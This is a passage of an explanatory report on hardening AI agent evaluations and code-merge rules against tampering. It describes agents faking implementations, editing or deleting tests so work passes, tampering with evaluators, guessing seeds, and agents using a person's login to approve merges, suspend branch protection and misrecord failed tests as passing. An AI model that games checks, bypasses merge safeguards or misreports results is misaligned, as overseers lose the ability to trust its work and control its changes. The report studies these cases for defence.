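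The design assumes the worst case in step 5, where the agent's code takes over both the environment and the adapter. The code can then send back any reply, but a message that all tests passed has no effect because the Oracle checks for values such as "ace". To forge a pass, the code has to return the right values for inputs that it first receives during grading, which in a well-tested task amounts to solving the task. A crash, a timeout or a malformed reply counts as a failure. If the infrastructure breaks down, the attempt has no verdict and never counts as a pass.

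Some tasks need no execution. In one, the agent has to find the winning moves from a picture of a chessboard and write them to a file. SplitBench reads the file within a size limit, and the Oracle compares the moves with the answer.

Houlamy and colleagues set four security goals for the design:

- Mutual isolation: the agent and the grader run in separate environments, and the agent's work crosses between them through one defined channel.
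- Verdict integrity: only the grader determines whether an attempt passes, even if the agent's code controls the environment where the tests run.
- Test case isolation: nothing that happens in one test case can affect another. The swap in polyglot-c-py fails for this reason, since the Python and C sides now run in different environments.
- Access control: the agent can reach only what the task's policy explicitly allows.

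To meet the last goal, SplitBench gives the agent at most two network routes out. A proxy allows access to the web domains on the task's list, and a relay forwards requests to the company that hosts the model. The relay blocks the host's other services by default, such as web search and file storage, because one run could use stored files to leave notes for the next. Because the proxy filters by whole domain, it can't stop the agent from downloading a published solution from a software repository that the task needs.

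Only the hidden data and a random seed that the evaluator picks for each run have to stay secret. The seed matters in tasks whose original tests draw random inputs, because an agent that knew the code but not the seed could not predict those inputs. The grading code can be public, which is useful because published benchmark code tends to end up in the training data of later models.

All of this still depends on trusting the task authors, the isolation mechanism and SplitBench's own programs, which can contain errors. In one conversion, the Oracle reserved memory based on a number from the agent's code, so a very large number could have exhausted the host's memory. After a reviewer found the flaw, Houlamy and colleagues put a memory limit on every Oracle.

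Trust in the mechanism is the weakest of these assumptions for a security evaluation. Houlamy and colleagues cite agents that have escaped containers and found new bugs in virtual machines, and assume that defensive programmes will get such bugs patched. That may be reasonable for a test of ordinary programming, but in a hacking test the agent's task is to find this sort of bug.

### How well SplitBench worked

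Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert every task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1, and succeeded with 180 of 202. AI agents rewrote the grading, at a median cost of about $10 per task at public prices. They converted 112 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks but only 68 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks.

Two agents, running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol, attempted the converted tasks normally as a check that conversion had not changed what the tasks measured. The original grader and SplitBench then graded the same files and agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons (98.7%). In 12 of the 18 disagreements, the agent had changed the test files or added broken tests of its own, which the original grader ran and SplitBench ignored. In five more, the original grader counted crashed tests as passes. The last involved a program that passed or failed depending on timing.

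Seven comparisons are missing because two conversions wrongly rejected submissions that contained symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. Even if all seven counted as disagreements, agreement would be 98.2%. Agents passed about as many tasks under SplitBench as before.

The agreement figure shows that conversion preserves a benchmark's meaning, but it doesn't measure security, because an exploit that fools both graders counts as agreement.

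In the experiment relevant to security, Claude Opus 5.5, which had also written and reviewed the conversions, tried to pass each task without solving it. On each task, it made one attempt knowing only SplitBench's general design and another in which it could see the task's grading code, but it never saw the hidden data. The model's built-in safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts, leaving 307.

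| Outcome | Knew the general design | Also knew the grading code |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
| SplitBench rejected the work | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
| Passed through weak original tests | 14 | 33 |
| Passed using answers that were already public | 7 | 5 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed through an error in the conversion | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

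The safeguards stopped 41 attempts in one condition and 12 in the other, so knowing the grading code seems to have helped the attacker. However, the two conditions covered different sets of tasks.

The zeros in the bottom row are encouraging but cover less than they seem to. The instructions told the attacker not to escape its container, attack the relay or the proxy, or gain extra privileges, because otherwise the safeguards kept stopping it. The experiment therefore tested the path from submitted files to verdict, not the defenses of the container, relay and proxy. Houlamy and colleagues reviewed the code for the relay, the proxy and the container settings separately. If the 307 attempts were independent, finding no flaws in them would still be compatible, at the 95% level, with a flaw that this kind of attacker finds about 1% of the time.

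Along with each conversion, the converting agent wrote attacks that tampered with the grading in ways suited to the task. The original graders accepted 230 of these 429 attacks, and SplitBench accepted none. The zero is partly a result of selection, because Houlamy and colleagues admitted a conversion to the study only if all its attacks failed against SplitBench. The 230 is more informative, since the admission rule did not require the original graders to accept any attacks.

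A smaller campaign gives a better comparison. In it, the same attacker targeted the original graders, and 71 of its 96 completed attempts passed without solving the task. SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71 submissions. The comparison still somewhat favours SplitBench, because the attacker designed those submissions to fool a different grader. The safeguards intervened in the other 264 of the 360 attempts, so the 96 may not be typical.

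### Weak tests and other leftovers

Most of the successful attacks on SplitBench exploited weak tests and did not depend on where the grading took place. NIST sets two requirements for a scoring function, that it capture the evaluator's intent and that it resist subversion by the model. SplitBench addresses the second, and 47 of the 64 undeserved passes came from tests that failed the first. In one task, the agent has to count the tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) in a dataset and write the number to a file. The test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the file, so one attacker passed by writing every number below ten million. In another, the agent has to write an interpreter for a type of processor. A script passed by printing one expected line and saving a prepared picture, without interpreting anything.

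Such tests turned up in 34 of the 180 converted tasks: 29 from Terminal-Bench, or 43% of its converted tasks, and five from DeepSWE, or about 4%. One model found these with at most two tries per task, so the true numbers are probably higher. Terminal-Bench has released four newer versions since 2.0, the latest with a hardened grader, but that would not by itself fix a test that checks the wrong thing.

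An AI reviewer had approved both of the faulty conversions. In the chessboard task, a comment in the Oracle's code stated the answer, and the attacker read it. In a task that asked for a working software package server, the conversion did not grade the server at all. Houlamy and colleagues advise anyone who converts a benchmark without running an attack campaign to have a person review every conversion.

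SplitBench also deliberately trusts some test results that the agent's code can forge. Most DeepSWE tasks include regression tests, sometimes thousands, which check that existing features still work. Rewriting them all would have taken a lot of work, so 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions accept the original test runner's report of whether these tests passed. A submission can't pass by forging that report alone, because it must still return the right values for the new feature. But a submission that added the feature and broke something else could hide the damage. This shortcut would be a poor choice for a security evaluation, where a change may quietly disable an existing protection.

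### Why one defence is not enough

An evaluation needs to stop the agent from both changing its score and seeing the test answers, since blocking one does little good if the agent can still do the other. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested the two defences separately in *RewardHackingAgents*. Their agents edited code to improve a machine learning model, which was scored on test data. An agent could cheat by tampering with the scoring program or by training the model on the test data. The tasks were predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of short texts.

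The study compares four "trust regimes", which are combinations of permissions. For each regime and each of two language models, a script carried out both kinds of cheating in 120 runs. The results were identical for the two models.

| Regime | Tampering with the evaluator | Using test data in training |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | Succeeded in every run | Succeeded in every run |
| Evaluator locked | Never succeeded | Succeeded in every run |
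| Test data blocked during training | Succeeded in every run | Never succeeded |
| Both defences | Never succeeded | Never succeeded |

Much of this follows from the design of the regimes. When the evaluator is locked, the system calculates the score with a clean copy stored elsewhere, so tampering with the agent's copy doesn't affect it. The experiment confirms that the locks work as intended against these scripts and that neither can replace the other. It provides little evidence about how they would perform against a more inventive attacker. For instance, the software that monitors access to test data can miss a file that the agent opens through a secondary program.

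Atinafu and Cohen also ran agents that they told to improve the score but did not tell to cheat. These agents tried to change the evaluator in half of the runs and never touched the test data. The one-half figure, which *BAITBENCH* cites, needs careful interpretation.

The runs were split equally between two types of agent, and the pooled rate was 0.5 for both language models. That rate would result if one type edited the evaluator every time and the other never did, in which case it would reflect how one agent was set up rather than how often agents in general tamper. The definition of an attempt is also broad, since any edit to the evaluation script counts, whatever its purpose. The language models, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5 (7 billion), were very small by current standards, so their failure to target the test data may reflect a lack of ability as much as a lack of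 inclination.

The delays are easier to interpret. Locking the evaluator made the median run 25–31% longer with these agents, but only about 2% longer in control runs where the agent changed nothing. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to active agents triggering more rounds of evaluation, each of which requires another trusted calculation. SplitBench hardly affected how long agents worked (for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a median of 157 seconds against 152), but these times exclude grading. Grading once at the end should add less delay than giving the agent a trusted score after every change.

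### Work that this method cannot grade

Houlamy and colleagues excluded 14 Terminal-Bench tasks because SplitBench could not grade them by design. Three asked for a running service, such as a server that must be up during grading, and SplitBench copies only files, not running programs. Four set a speed target, which is hard to check when the agent's code controls the environment where the grader would measure the time. Five needed special privileges or access to system directories. In the other two, the agent could leave its work outside any set of directories that SplitBench could sensibly capture. SplitBench also cannot grade a task that needs network access during the test or one that depends on comparing several fresh runs.

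These gaps matter more for security evaluations than for programming tests, because the result of an attack is often a change to a running system. Some hacking tests can still follow the same principle without SplitBench. In a puzzle like Cybench's, a grader running elsewhere can compare the agent's flag with the right one. For the email assistant, the mock mail service's record is good evidence as long as the service runs outside the assistant's environment and the assistant can affect it only by sending messages. A test in which the agent must take full control of a server is harder to grade, because the agent may have altered any record on that server before the grader reads it. The evaluator needs evidence from outside the server, such as network traffic.

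SplitBench also can't detect how an agent reached its result, because the Oracle compares only values. All three faked implementations exploited this. One was supposed to add rolling statistics to a software library, but passed the work to another library that already had them. Another was supposed to make a library reject dangerous line breaks in web headers. It left the library unchanged and replaced the adapter's function with one that spotted line breaks and reported a rejection, so the grader recorded the security flaw as fixed when it was still there.

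Better tests would catch some of these cases, but the others require a review of how the agent worked. BenchShield combines records from the test infrastructure with the judgements of several AI auditors to determine whether an agent used an available shortcut. Zheng and colleagues tried it on 144 runs. It gave a verdict on 126 of them and was right 96% of the time, while a language model that saw only the agent's transcript and the outcome was right 36% of the time. But BenchShield also wrongly flagged three of the 40 honest runs it judged on tasks that offered a way to cheat. Houlamy and colleagues would let such reviews inform a human decision but not change a verdict automatically, since the agent writes its own transcript and could use it to mislead the reviewer.

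## Who writes, holds and changes the fixtures

Even when no agent can reach the grader, the grader still compares the agent's work with what someone wrote down as the right answer, and weak tests let work that should fail pass even in SplitBench. An evaluation therefore also needs rules about who may write fixtures, read their hidden data, and change them once the results are known.

| Right | What the developer could do with it | What the tested agent could do with it |
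|---|---|---|
| Write fixtures | Pick cases that its system already handles | Add or edit tests so that its own work passes |
| Read hidden data | Train on the answers, or train only for what the test covers | Copy the answers |
| Change fixtures after the results | Drop or rewrite the cases that its system failed | Alter expected answers that a later run will use |

Technical barriers like those in the last section can stop the agent from writing, holding or changing the fixtures. The developer is harder to exclude because it knows the product best, often pays for the test and is usually the first to notice a faulty case.

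### How the wording of a threat moves the score

Even an honest fixture author influences the test result. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) took three published agent-security tests and changed only the text the agent reads, mainly the names of its tools. They kept the attack, the harmful action, the environment and the scoring rule the same.

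In a study covering 28,904 runs, researchers changed how dangerous some tools sounded in three benchmarks. Agent Security Bench (ASB) offers the agent a malicious tool, often with a telltale name such as DNSPoisoning, which the researchers changed to DNSConfiguration. MCPTox hides a malicious instruction in the description of a tool with an innocent name, so they gave those tools alarming names. AgentDojo places malicious instructions in the data that ordinary tools return, and the researchers made one of those tools sound dangerous.

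| Test and change | Model | Attack success before | After | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB, alarming names made neutral | GPT-5-mini | 36.7% | 48.3% | +11.7 (4.4 to 19.1) |
| ASB, alarming names made neutral | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9% | 34.1% | +13.2 (6.3 to 21.1) |
| MCPTox, neutral names made alarming | GPT-5-mini | 32.0% | 21.0% | −11.0 (−15.6 to −6.6) |
| MCPTox, neutral names made alarming | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.0% | 4.9% | −4.1 (−7.6 to −1.0) |
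| AgentDojo, ordinary tool made alarming | GPT-4o-mini | 22.7% | 22.2% | −0.5 (−3.7 to 2.5) |

(The ASB figures count an attack as successful only if the agent used the malicious tool and never refused.)

On ASB, changing the names affects the results almost as much as changing the model. With the original names, Claude Haiku 4.5 looks far safer than GPT-5-mini. If one evaluator tested Haiku with neutral names and another tested GPT-5-mini with the original ones, the two models would look about equal, with Haiku at 34.1% and GPT-5-mini at 36.7%. A developer that writes its own fixtures could, possibly without noticing, gain ten points from its choice of names without improving its product.

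It isn't clear why the names matter. Alarming words explain only part of the effect. On MCPTox, harmless names with the same length, capitalisation and number of tokens as the alarming ones produced 8.5 of the 11 points on GPT-5-mini, but had almost no effect on Haiku. On ASB, the neutral names may also have changed what the tools appeared to do. Karamchandani and colleagues tried to build a stricter set, but dropped the experiment because only 10 of 30 candidate names passed a blind check that they still described the same function. Small differences mean little, because two versions of MCPTox with identical text gave GPT-5-mini results 2.1 points apart.

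Karamchandani and colleagues recommend testing at least one reworded version and reporting how much the score changes. They also recommend reporting the highest success rate across versions when a real attacker would choose the wording. That seems right for ASB, since an attacker can call a malicious tool anything. Reporting the highest rate also stops whoever writes the fixtures from benefiting from a lucky choice of words.

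### What OpenAI could see of FrontierMath

In January 2025, a public dispute arose over the right to read the fixtures in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. OpenAI had reported a record score on it for its o3 model, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role in the project. Meyer (2025) covered the reaction for Fortune in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

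*Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the terms of Epoch AI's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. OpenAI would get only the problem statements for those 50. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems and answers to anyone else. It had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly.

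Epoch AI said in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the material. *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, from The Decoder, reports that Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its o3 score accurately, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the holdout set.

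Epoch AI later made that comparison with newer models. By then it had added Tier 4, a harder set of 48 private problems, and was withholding 20 of them from OpenAI entirely. In the easier Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had all 290 private problems but the solutions to only 237. If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, its models should have done better on the problems whose solutions it had. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those problems in Tiers 1–3 and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, however, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't. Neither difference was statistically significant. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the same pattern in Tier 4 for an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 18% of the problems OpenAI had and 50% of those it didn't.

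These results show no sign that OpenAI broke its promise, but the comparison could only have detected a gross breach. With 53 held-out solutions in Tiers 1–3, the margin of error on the gap is about 15 points either way. The held-out problems may also have been easier or harder than the rest. A holdout set works better if the evaluator draws it at random and makes it large enough to detect the smallest advantage that would matter. The evaluator should also withhold the problems, not just the solutions, because a developer that has a problem can pay someone to solve it.

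The holdout set did not address OpenAI's ownership of the problems. As the owner, OpenAI could refuse to let outsiders see them, so it could block checks on a test it was using to promote its own model.

### Training for the test without seeing the answers

A developer that never trains on the fixtures can still raise its system's score by knowing what they cover. Suppose the developer of the email assistant learns that the evaluator always puts its malicious instructions in the body of a message. The developer trains the assistant to distrust message bodies and does nothing about attachments or calendar invitations. The score rises without any cheating, but the assistant is still easy to attack through those other routes.

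In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model this choice as a game. The evaluator announces how it will select and score tasks, the developer decides what to train for, and then the evaluator draws the tasks and publishes the score. Users care about a wide range of tasks, and the evaluator knows only some of them. If it announces a fixed list, the developer has no reason to train for anything else. If it keeps the list private and draws a task at random, the developer does best by training for everything it thinks might come up, in proportion to how likely each task seems. This can include tasks the evaluator has never thought of.

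The benefit depends on the developer overestimating the evaluator. A developer that correctly guesses the evaluator's blind spots will neglect them, just as it would with a public list, and each round of testing makes guessing easier. Truong and colleagues consider a developer that starts out knowing every task and how much each one matters, then revises its beliefs as it sees what the evaluator tests. If the evaluator reveals *k* tasks in each of *t* rounds, out of *N* tasks in all, the loss to users is at most

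$$4B\,\frac{kt}{kt+N}$$

where *B* is the largest difference in score that two models could have on any task. The formula is informative only in the early rounds. Users can never lose more than *B*, and the bound reaches that level once the evaluator has revealed a third as many tasks as exist. With 900 tasks and ten revealed per round, this happens in round 30.

Revealing fewer tasks per round slows the leak but makes each score noisier, because the score's variance is roughly proportional to 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of tasks revealed. The evaluator can address this tradeoff by continually finding and filling gaps in its tests, for example from reports of failures in real use. Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 tasks requiring eight skills, only four of which the evaluator could test at first. The loss kept growing without corrections, but with them it rose for a while and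 then fell. Results were worst when the evaluator published every task and seldom updated the set, which is how Truong and colleagues describe many benchmarks today.

The simulation built its tasks from real test data but represented the developer with a formula. Real developers may be slower to exploit what they learn, or may want a broadly capable product whatever the test rewards. Security evaluators can still follow the practical advice with little effort by varying where and how attacks appear, not announcing the list of attacks, and adding cases after each real incident.

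### Fixing a version before the run

If fixtures are kept secret from the developer and only the evaluator can see them, nobody else can tell whether the evaluator changed them after seeing the results. Publishing a hash of the fixtures before the test solves this without revealing them. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 hexadecimal digits. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one. The word "hello" gives a string that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3.

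Suppose the evaluator of the email assistant has prepared 200 cases. Each case file contains a mailbox, the location of the planted instruction and a definition of a breach.

1. Someone who did not write the case reviews it, and the evaluator freezes the set.
2. For each case, the evaluator draws a long random number, joins it to the file and calculates the hash of the two together.
3. It publishes the 200 hashes in order, with a date and a version name, and sends copies to the developer and to an outside party so that it cannot quietly replace them.
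4. It runs the test and keeps the evidence, including the mock mail service's records.
5. After the results are in, someone on the evaluator's side rewrites case 17 so that sending a confidential file outside the company no longer counts as a breach. The assistant's fail becomes a pass.
6. A checker asks for case 17 and its random number and recalculates the hash. The rewritten file does not match. If the evaluator hands over the original file instead, the hash matches, but when the checker grades the stored evidence by that file, the assistant fails.

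Without the random number, a developer who knew the 40 messages in a mailbox but not which one contained the planted instruction could hash all 40 possible versions of the file and see which one matched.

Because each case has its own hash, the checker can open a sample and leave the rest secret. If the evaluator had altered ten of the 200 cases, opening 20 at random would catch at least one about 66% of the time, and opening 50 about 95% of the time.

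A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed. The file may still be a bad test, and the developer may have obtained a copy. An evaluator could also publish hashes for several test sets and later report only the one that gave a convenient result, so the evaluator should state which set will count when publishing the hashes.

Karamchandani and colleagues followed a simple form of this practice. They saved and hashed their reworded fixtures and did not regenerate them after seeing how the models behaved. They added the harmless matched names to MCPTox after the first results, but they disclosed this and fixed both the names and the analysis method before running any model on them. This makes the late addition much easier to trust than an undisclosed one.

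In some SplitBench tasks, a program generates the fixtures from a random seed when the run begins. The evaluator can publish a hash of the seed and the program beforehand and reveal both afterwards, which stops the evaluator from trying many seeds and keeping the best result. The seed has to be long enough that an agent can't find it by trying every possibility. In a probe of a machine learning benchmark, Shao and colleagues describe an agent that tried about 200,000 possible seeds until one reproduced the first round of the test, and that seed revealed the best move in every later round.

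Even a perfect seed does not help if the program's output follows a predictable pattern. In another probe, the task was to work out which variables in a dataset cause others. The program always listed causes before their effects, and an agent that relied on this order raised its score from 0.018 to 0.639.

### Correcting fixtures after the results

Evaluators have to allow some changes after the run, because many errors come to light only when a capable system fails a case it should have passed. One example is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI created in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem,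 and another team checked whatever they flagged.

OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name that appeared nowhere in the task. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the task description. The remaining 5.1% had other faults. Even if the 362 unaudited problems were flawless, the roughly 82 flawed ones would make up about 16% of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass the tests for those 82, a perfect programmer would have scored about 84%, slightly above the best reported score of 80.9%.

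GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter that the task did not mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem, over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task for at least some problems. GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them, so a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

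OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found contamination rarer and milder. Shao and colleagues still found score-relevant shortcuts in 14 of the 130 SWE-bench Pro runs they had picked as suspicious. In one case, public information about a code change revealed the fix.

The way OpenAI chose its 138 problems shows why the right to change fixtures is dangerous even when it is used carefully. OpenAI looked for errors among the problems that its own model often failed, so it was bound to find mainly tests that were too strict. Suppose a test of 200 cases contains ten that wrongly fail a system and ten that wrongly pass it. Correcting all 20 does not change the score, while correcting only the wrongful fails raises it by five percentage points. OpenAI used its findings to retire the benchmark, not to claim a higher score, so the bias did little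 harm here. A developer that corrected its own test in this way would inflate its result, even if each change was justified.

The developer should therefore be able to report a suspected error but not decide on it. A reviewer who did not write the case and does not know which system would gain should make the decision, and should also check a sample of passes. The evaluator then issues a new version with a new hash, regrades every system on it, and publishes the old and new scores together.

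Epoch AI did much of this when it corrected FrontierMath. In May 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that new scores would wait for a thorough human review. The change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, dated 12 June, lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. The old version remains online as *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, with dated names for its public and private sets. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the corrections raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models much the same.

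The higher scores are also weak evidence about the earlier dispute. A model that had memorised a wrong answer from the solutions would have lost credit when Epoch AI corrected it. The overall rise suggests that models had more often given right answers that the old version marked wrong.

### Secrecy and outside checking

FrontierMath better illustrates the risk of secrecy because its problems were private. Scores on it circulated for a year and a half while more than a third of the problems contained errors, and outsiders could not have checked most of the problems. Publishing a benchmark lets outsiders look for errors, and researchers found many of the grading flaws described earlier because they could read the benchmarks' code. Publication does not guarantee that anyone will find the errors or act on them, since SWE-bench Verified was also public for about a year and a half before OpenAI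 published its audit.

Publishing the cases also lets later models train on them. The best compromise is probably to publish only the grading code and rules from the start, which SplitBench's design allows, and to keep the cases and answers private while the evaluator still relies on them.

Staged disclosure extends this compromise over time. Before the test, the evaluator publishes the rules, the hashes and a few sample cases. An outside reviewer, who has no stake in the result and promises confidentiality, reads the complete set. After the results are in, the developer sees the cases its system failed and can contest them. The evaluator doesn't count those cases in later tests of that developer's systems. Once it has written replacements, it publishes the old cases with their random numbers so anyone can check them against the hashes.

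Epoch AI's twelve public FrontierMath problems are a small step in this direction. If 42% of the problems in a set are flawed, a random sample of twelve would include about five flawed ones on average, and fewer than one such sample in 600 would include none. A small sample can therefore show that a test is badly flawed, though it can't locate the errors outside the sample. The sample has to be random, and someone has to check it. In OpenAI's audit, at least six engineers checked each problem.

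Staged disclosure also requires a steady supply of new cases. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a large public evaluation project, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, although researchers were producing hundreds a year. Published attacks can also help real attackers, so the evaluator may have to show working attacks only to the outside reviewer until the affected products have been repaired.

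For some tests, the evaluator can use questions that nobody has answered, so the developer has no answers to read in advance. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces 68 open mathematical problems, for which the Lean software checks any proof a model submits. When a problem is solved, Epoch AI compares the solution's date with the latest date covered by the models' training data. As of late October 2026, every solution was more recent than that date.

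The problem statements can still contain errors, and a mistranslated problem may be much easier to prove than the real one. Epoch AI had an AI translate 18 of the 68 problems into Lean and warns that mistakes may remain. An evaluator who does this should have someone else check the translations, particularly if the evaluator will later test the same model. The closest equivalent in security is a search for unknown vulnerabilities in real software. If the agent finds one, it and anyone who reads its logs have a working way into other people's systems.

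## Who may merge a change

Most teams keep their fixtures, graders and product code in a shared repository. Anyone who can change the official copy can weaken a test or switch off a check, so the rules in the last section depend on who has that access. Software teams control that access with merge rules. They wrote those rules for human colleagues, but agents now write many of the changes.

### How a change reaches the official version

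A repository holds a project's files and the history of every change to them. The official version is usually a branch called main. To change it, an engineer or an agent makes a separate branch, edits the files there and opens a *pull request* to propose merging the edits into main. Colleagues can see the edited lines in the pull request.

Opening a pull request usually starts automated checks. These include tests, which run the proposed version and compare its behavior with what the test's author expected. On GitHub, the hosting platform used in most of the evidence below, files called workflows define which checks run and how.

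Checks and reviews are only advisory unless they are enforced, which branch protection can do. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes settings that block a merge until the required checks pass and a set number of people with write access approve it. A project can also cancel approvals when someone adds new edits, or require approval from someone other than the person who made the last edit. By default, these rules do not apply to administrators.

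### A veto without an approval

A change can't be merged if a required check fails. If the check passes, someone still has to approve the change, and whoever approves it shares responsibility for what it does. In most cases, an evaluator should be able to block a change but not approve one.

NIST's limits bar assessors from approving repairs or acting as management. A required merge check stays within these limits if the developer decides beforehand which results will block a merge. The evaluator then only reports results, and the developer's rule determines whether the merge is blocked. The developer also needs a way to override the rule in case the evaluator's equipment breaks down, but only a named manager should be able to do so, and each override should be recorded.

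Denying the evaluator the power to approve changes also limits the damage if someone steals its credentials. The thief could hold up releases or report false passes, but couldn't put code into the product unless the developer's reviewers accepted it.

On GitHub, anyone with write access can normally report the result of any check, so an agent with that access could report that the evaluator's test had passed. A project can prevent this by naming one app as the only accepted source of the result. GitHub also treats a skipped check as a pass, so the evaluator's app should never mark a test it couldn't run as skipped. A reviewer can object by requesting changes, but that is a weaker veto because anyone with write access can dismiss the objection if the reviewer is unavailable, unless the project restricts that power.

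### An agent repairs a hole and shortens the test

Suppose an evaluator has found that a planted instruction can make the email assistant send a confidential file to an outside address. The developer's security team adds a test with three cases, one each for an outside address in the To, Cc and Bcc fields, and gives the evaluator a copy. The team then asks a coding agent to fix the vulnerability. The request may be as short as "Fix the failing tests", a sample instruction in GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* (2026). The agent writes a filter that covers To and Cc but not Bcc, then deletes the Bcc case from the test, calling it outdated.

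With sensible rules in place, the change goes through these steps:

1. The agent opens a pull request from its own account. GitHub holds back the workflows until a person has looked at the proposed files and started the run.
2. The repository's own test runs as the agent left it, with two cases, and passes.
3. The evaluator's check runs all three cases from a copy that the agent can't edit. The Bcc case fails, so GitHub refuses to merge.
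4. Because the pull request changes a test file, GitHub also asks for approval from the file's owner, a security engineer. She notices the deleted case and asks the agent to restore it.
5. The agent restores the case and extends the filter, and all the checks pass on the new version.
6. The security engineer and a colleague who did not request the repair approve that version.
7. An account whose approvals don't count, and which can't alter the rules, merges it.

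| Question | Rule | If the rule is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the test? | Its owner must approve any edit | Any colleague can approve the deletion, and the repository stops testing Bcc |
| Which version runs? | The evaluator runs its own copy as well | Only the shortened test runs, and it passes with the hole open |
| Who can edit the workflow? | A person must approve any edit | The agent can drop the test from the checks |
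| Who approves? | People other than the requester approve the final version | The agent can approve its own work through a person's account, or delete the case after approval |
| Whose token merges? | The merging account can't change the rules | The agent can suspend the rules, merge, and restore them |

Of these safeguards, only the evaluator's copy catches the deletion without anyone having to notice it. Without that copy, catching it depends on how carefully the security engineer reads the change. The last rule matters most because an account that can suspend the rules can get around all the others.

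### Current rules at GitHub and in SLSA

GitHub puts extra limits on its own coding agent, Copilot. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the person who asked for a change can't supply a required approval for it, so nobody can both request a change and accept it alone. Workflows don't run on the agent's changes until a person approves the run, because a workflow may have access to passwords and other secrets. Administrators have been able to switch off this second limit since March (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026).

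In September, GitHub began letting Copilot approve changes as well. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes the setting as off by default, and administrators can limit which files it covers. A project that turns it on should not let Copilot approve changes to tests, workflows or anything that grants permissions, since an AI reviewer may miss the same problems as the agent that wrote the change.

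A CODEOWNERS file assigns parts of a repository to people or teams, and a project can require an owner's approval for any change to those parts. GitHub's *About code owners* says that GitHub reads the file from the branch that would receive the change, so editing the file in a pull request doesn't change who must approve that pull request. The file is easy to get wrong. If two people own a test, either can approve a change to it. If several lines match a file, only the last one counts, so a line giving all tests to the security team has no effect on Python tests if a later line gives all Python files to every engineer. The CODEOWNERS file also needs an owner, or someone could change it with an ordinary approval.

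Owners must have write access, so an evaluator that owned the tests could approve changes as well as block them. It is better for the developer's security engineer to own the tests in the repository and for the evaluator to keep its copy elsewhere.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of standards for showing how a piece of software was produced. At Level 3 of SLSA's *Source* track, the platform must enforce the organisation's own merge rules. Level 4 also requires two "trusted persons" to agree to the final version of every change to a protected branch. A trusted person is a human the organisation has authorised, and the two can be the author and a reviewer or two reviewers. When the author is an agent, the plainest reading is that two people must review the change. If a project requires only one approval, a Copilot change can satisfy GitHub's rule with one reviewer,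 which may not be enough for Level 4.

SLSA also lets an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot", such as a bot that updates software components, provided no single party can influence the robot's identity or code. A coding agent fits this description poorly, because text it reads while working can change what it does. An organisation that exempted one anyway might claim Level 4 for code that nobody had read.

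### When an agent uses a person's account

GitHub's limits on Copilot don't apply to an agent that is logged in as a person. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines this problem at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji leads a three-person engineering team. From 3 October 2026, all 263 merges into main, excluding a bot's routine updates, had a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's. In 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and an agent submitted it each time. Manji had made some of those decisions and left others to the agents, without recording which. The 27% is therefore the share of merges whose approval nobody can now attribute to either Manji or an agent, and a person may have looked at many of those changes.

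Agents used the same login to change branch protection. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. During an emergency repair over the next two days, scripts repeatedly suspended the rules for individual merges. One script read the wrong test status and recorded four merges as passing, although three had failed the test and the fourth had not started it.

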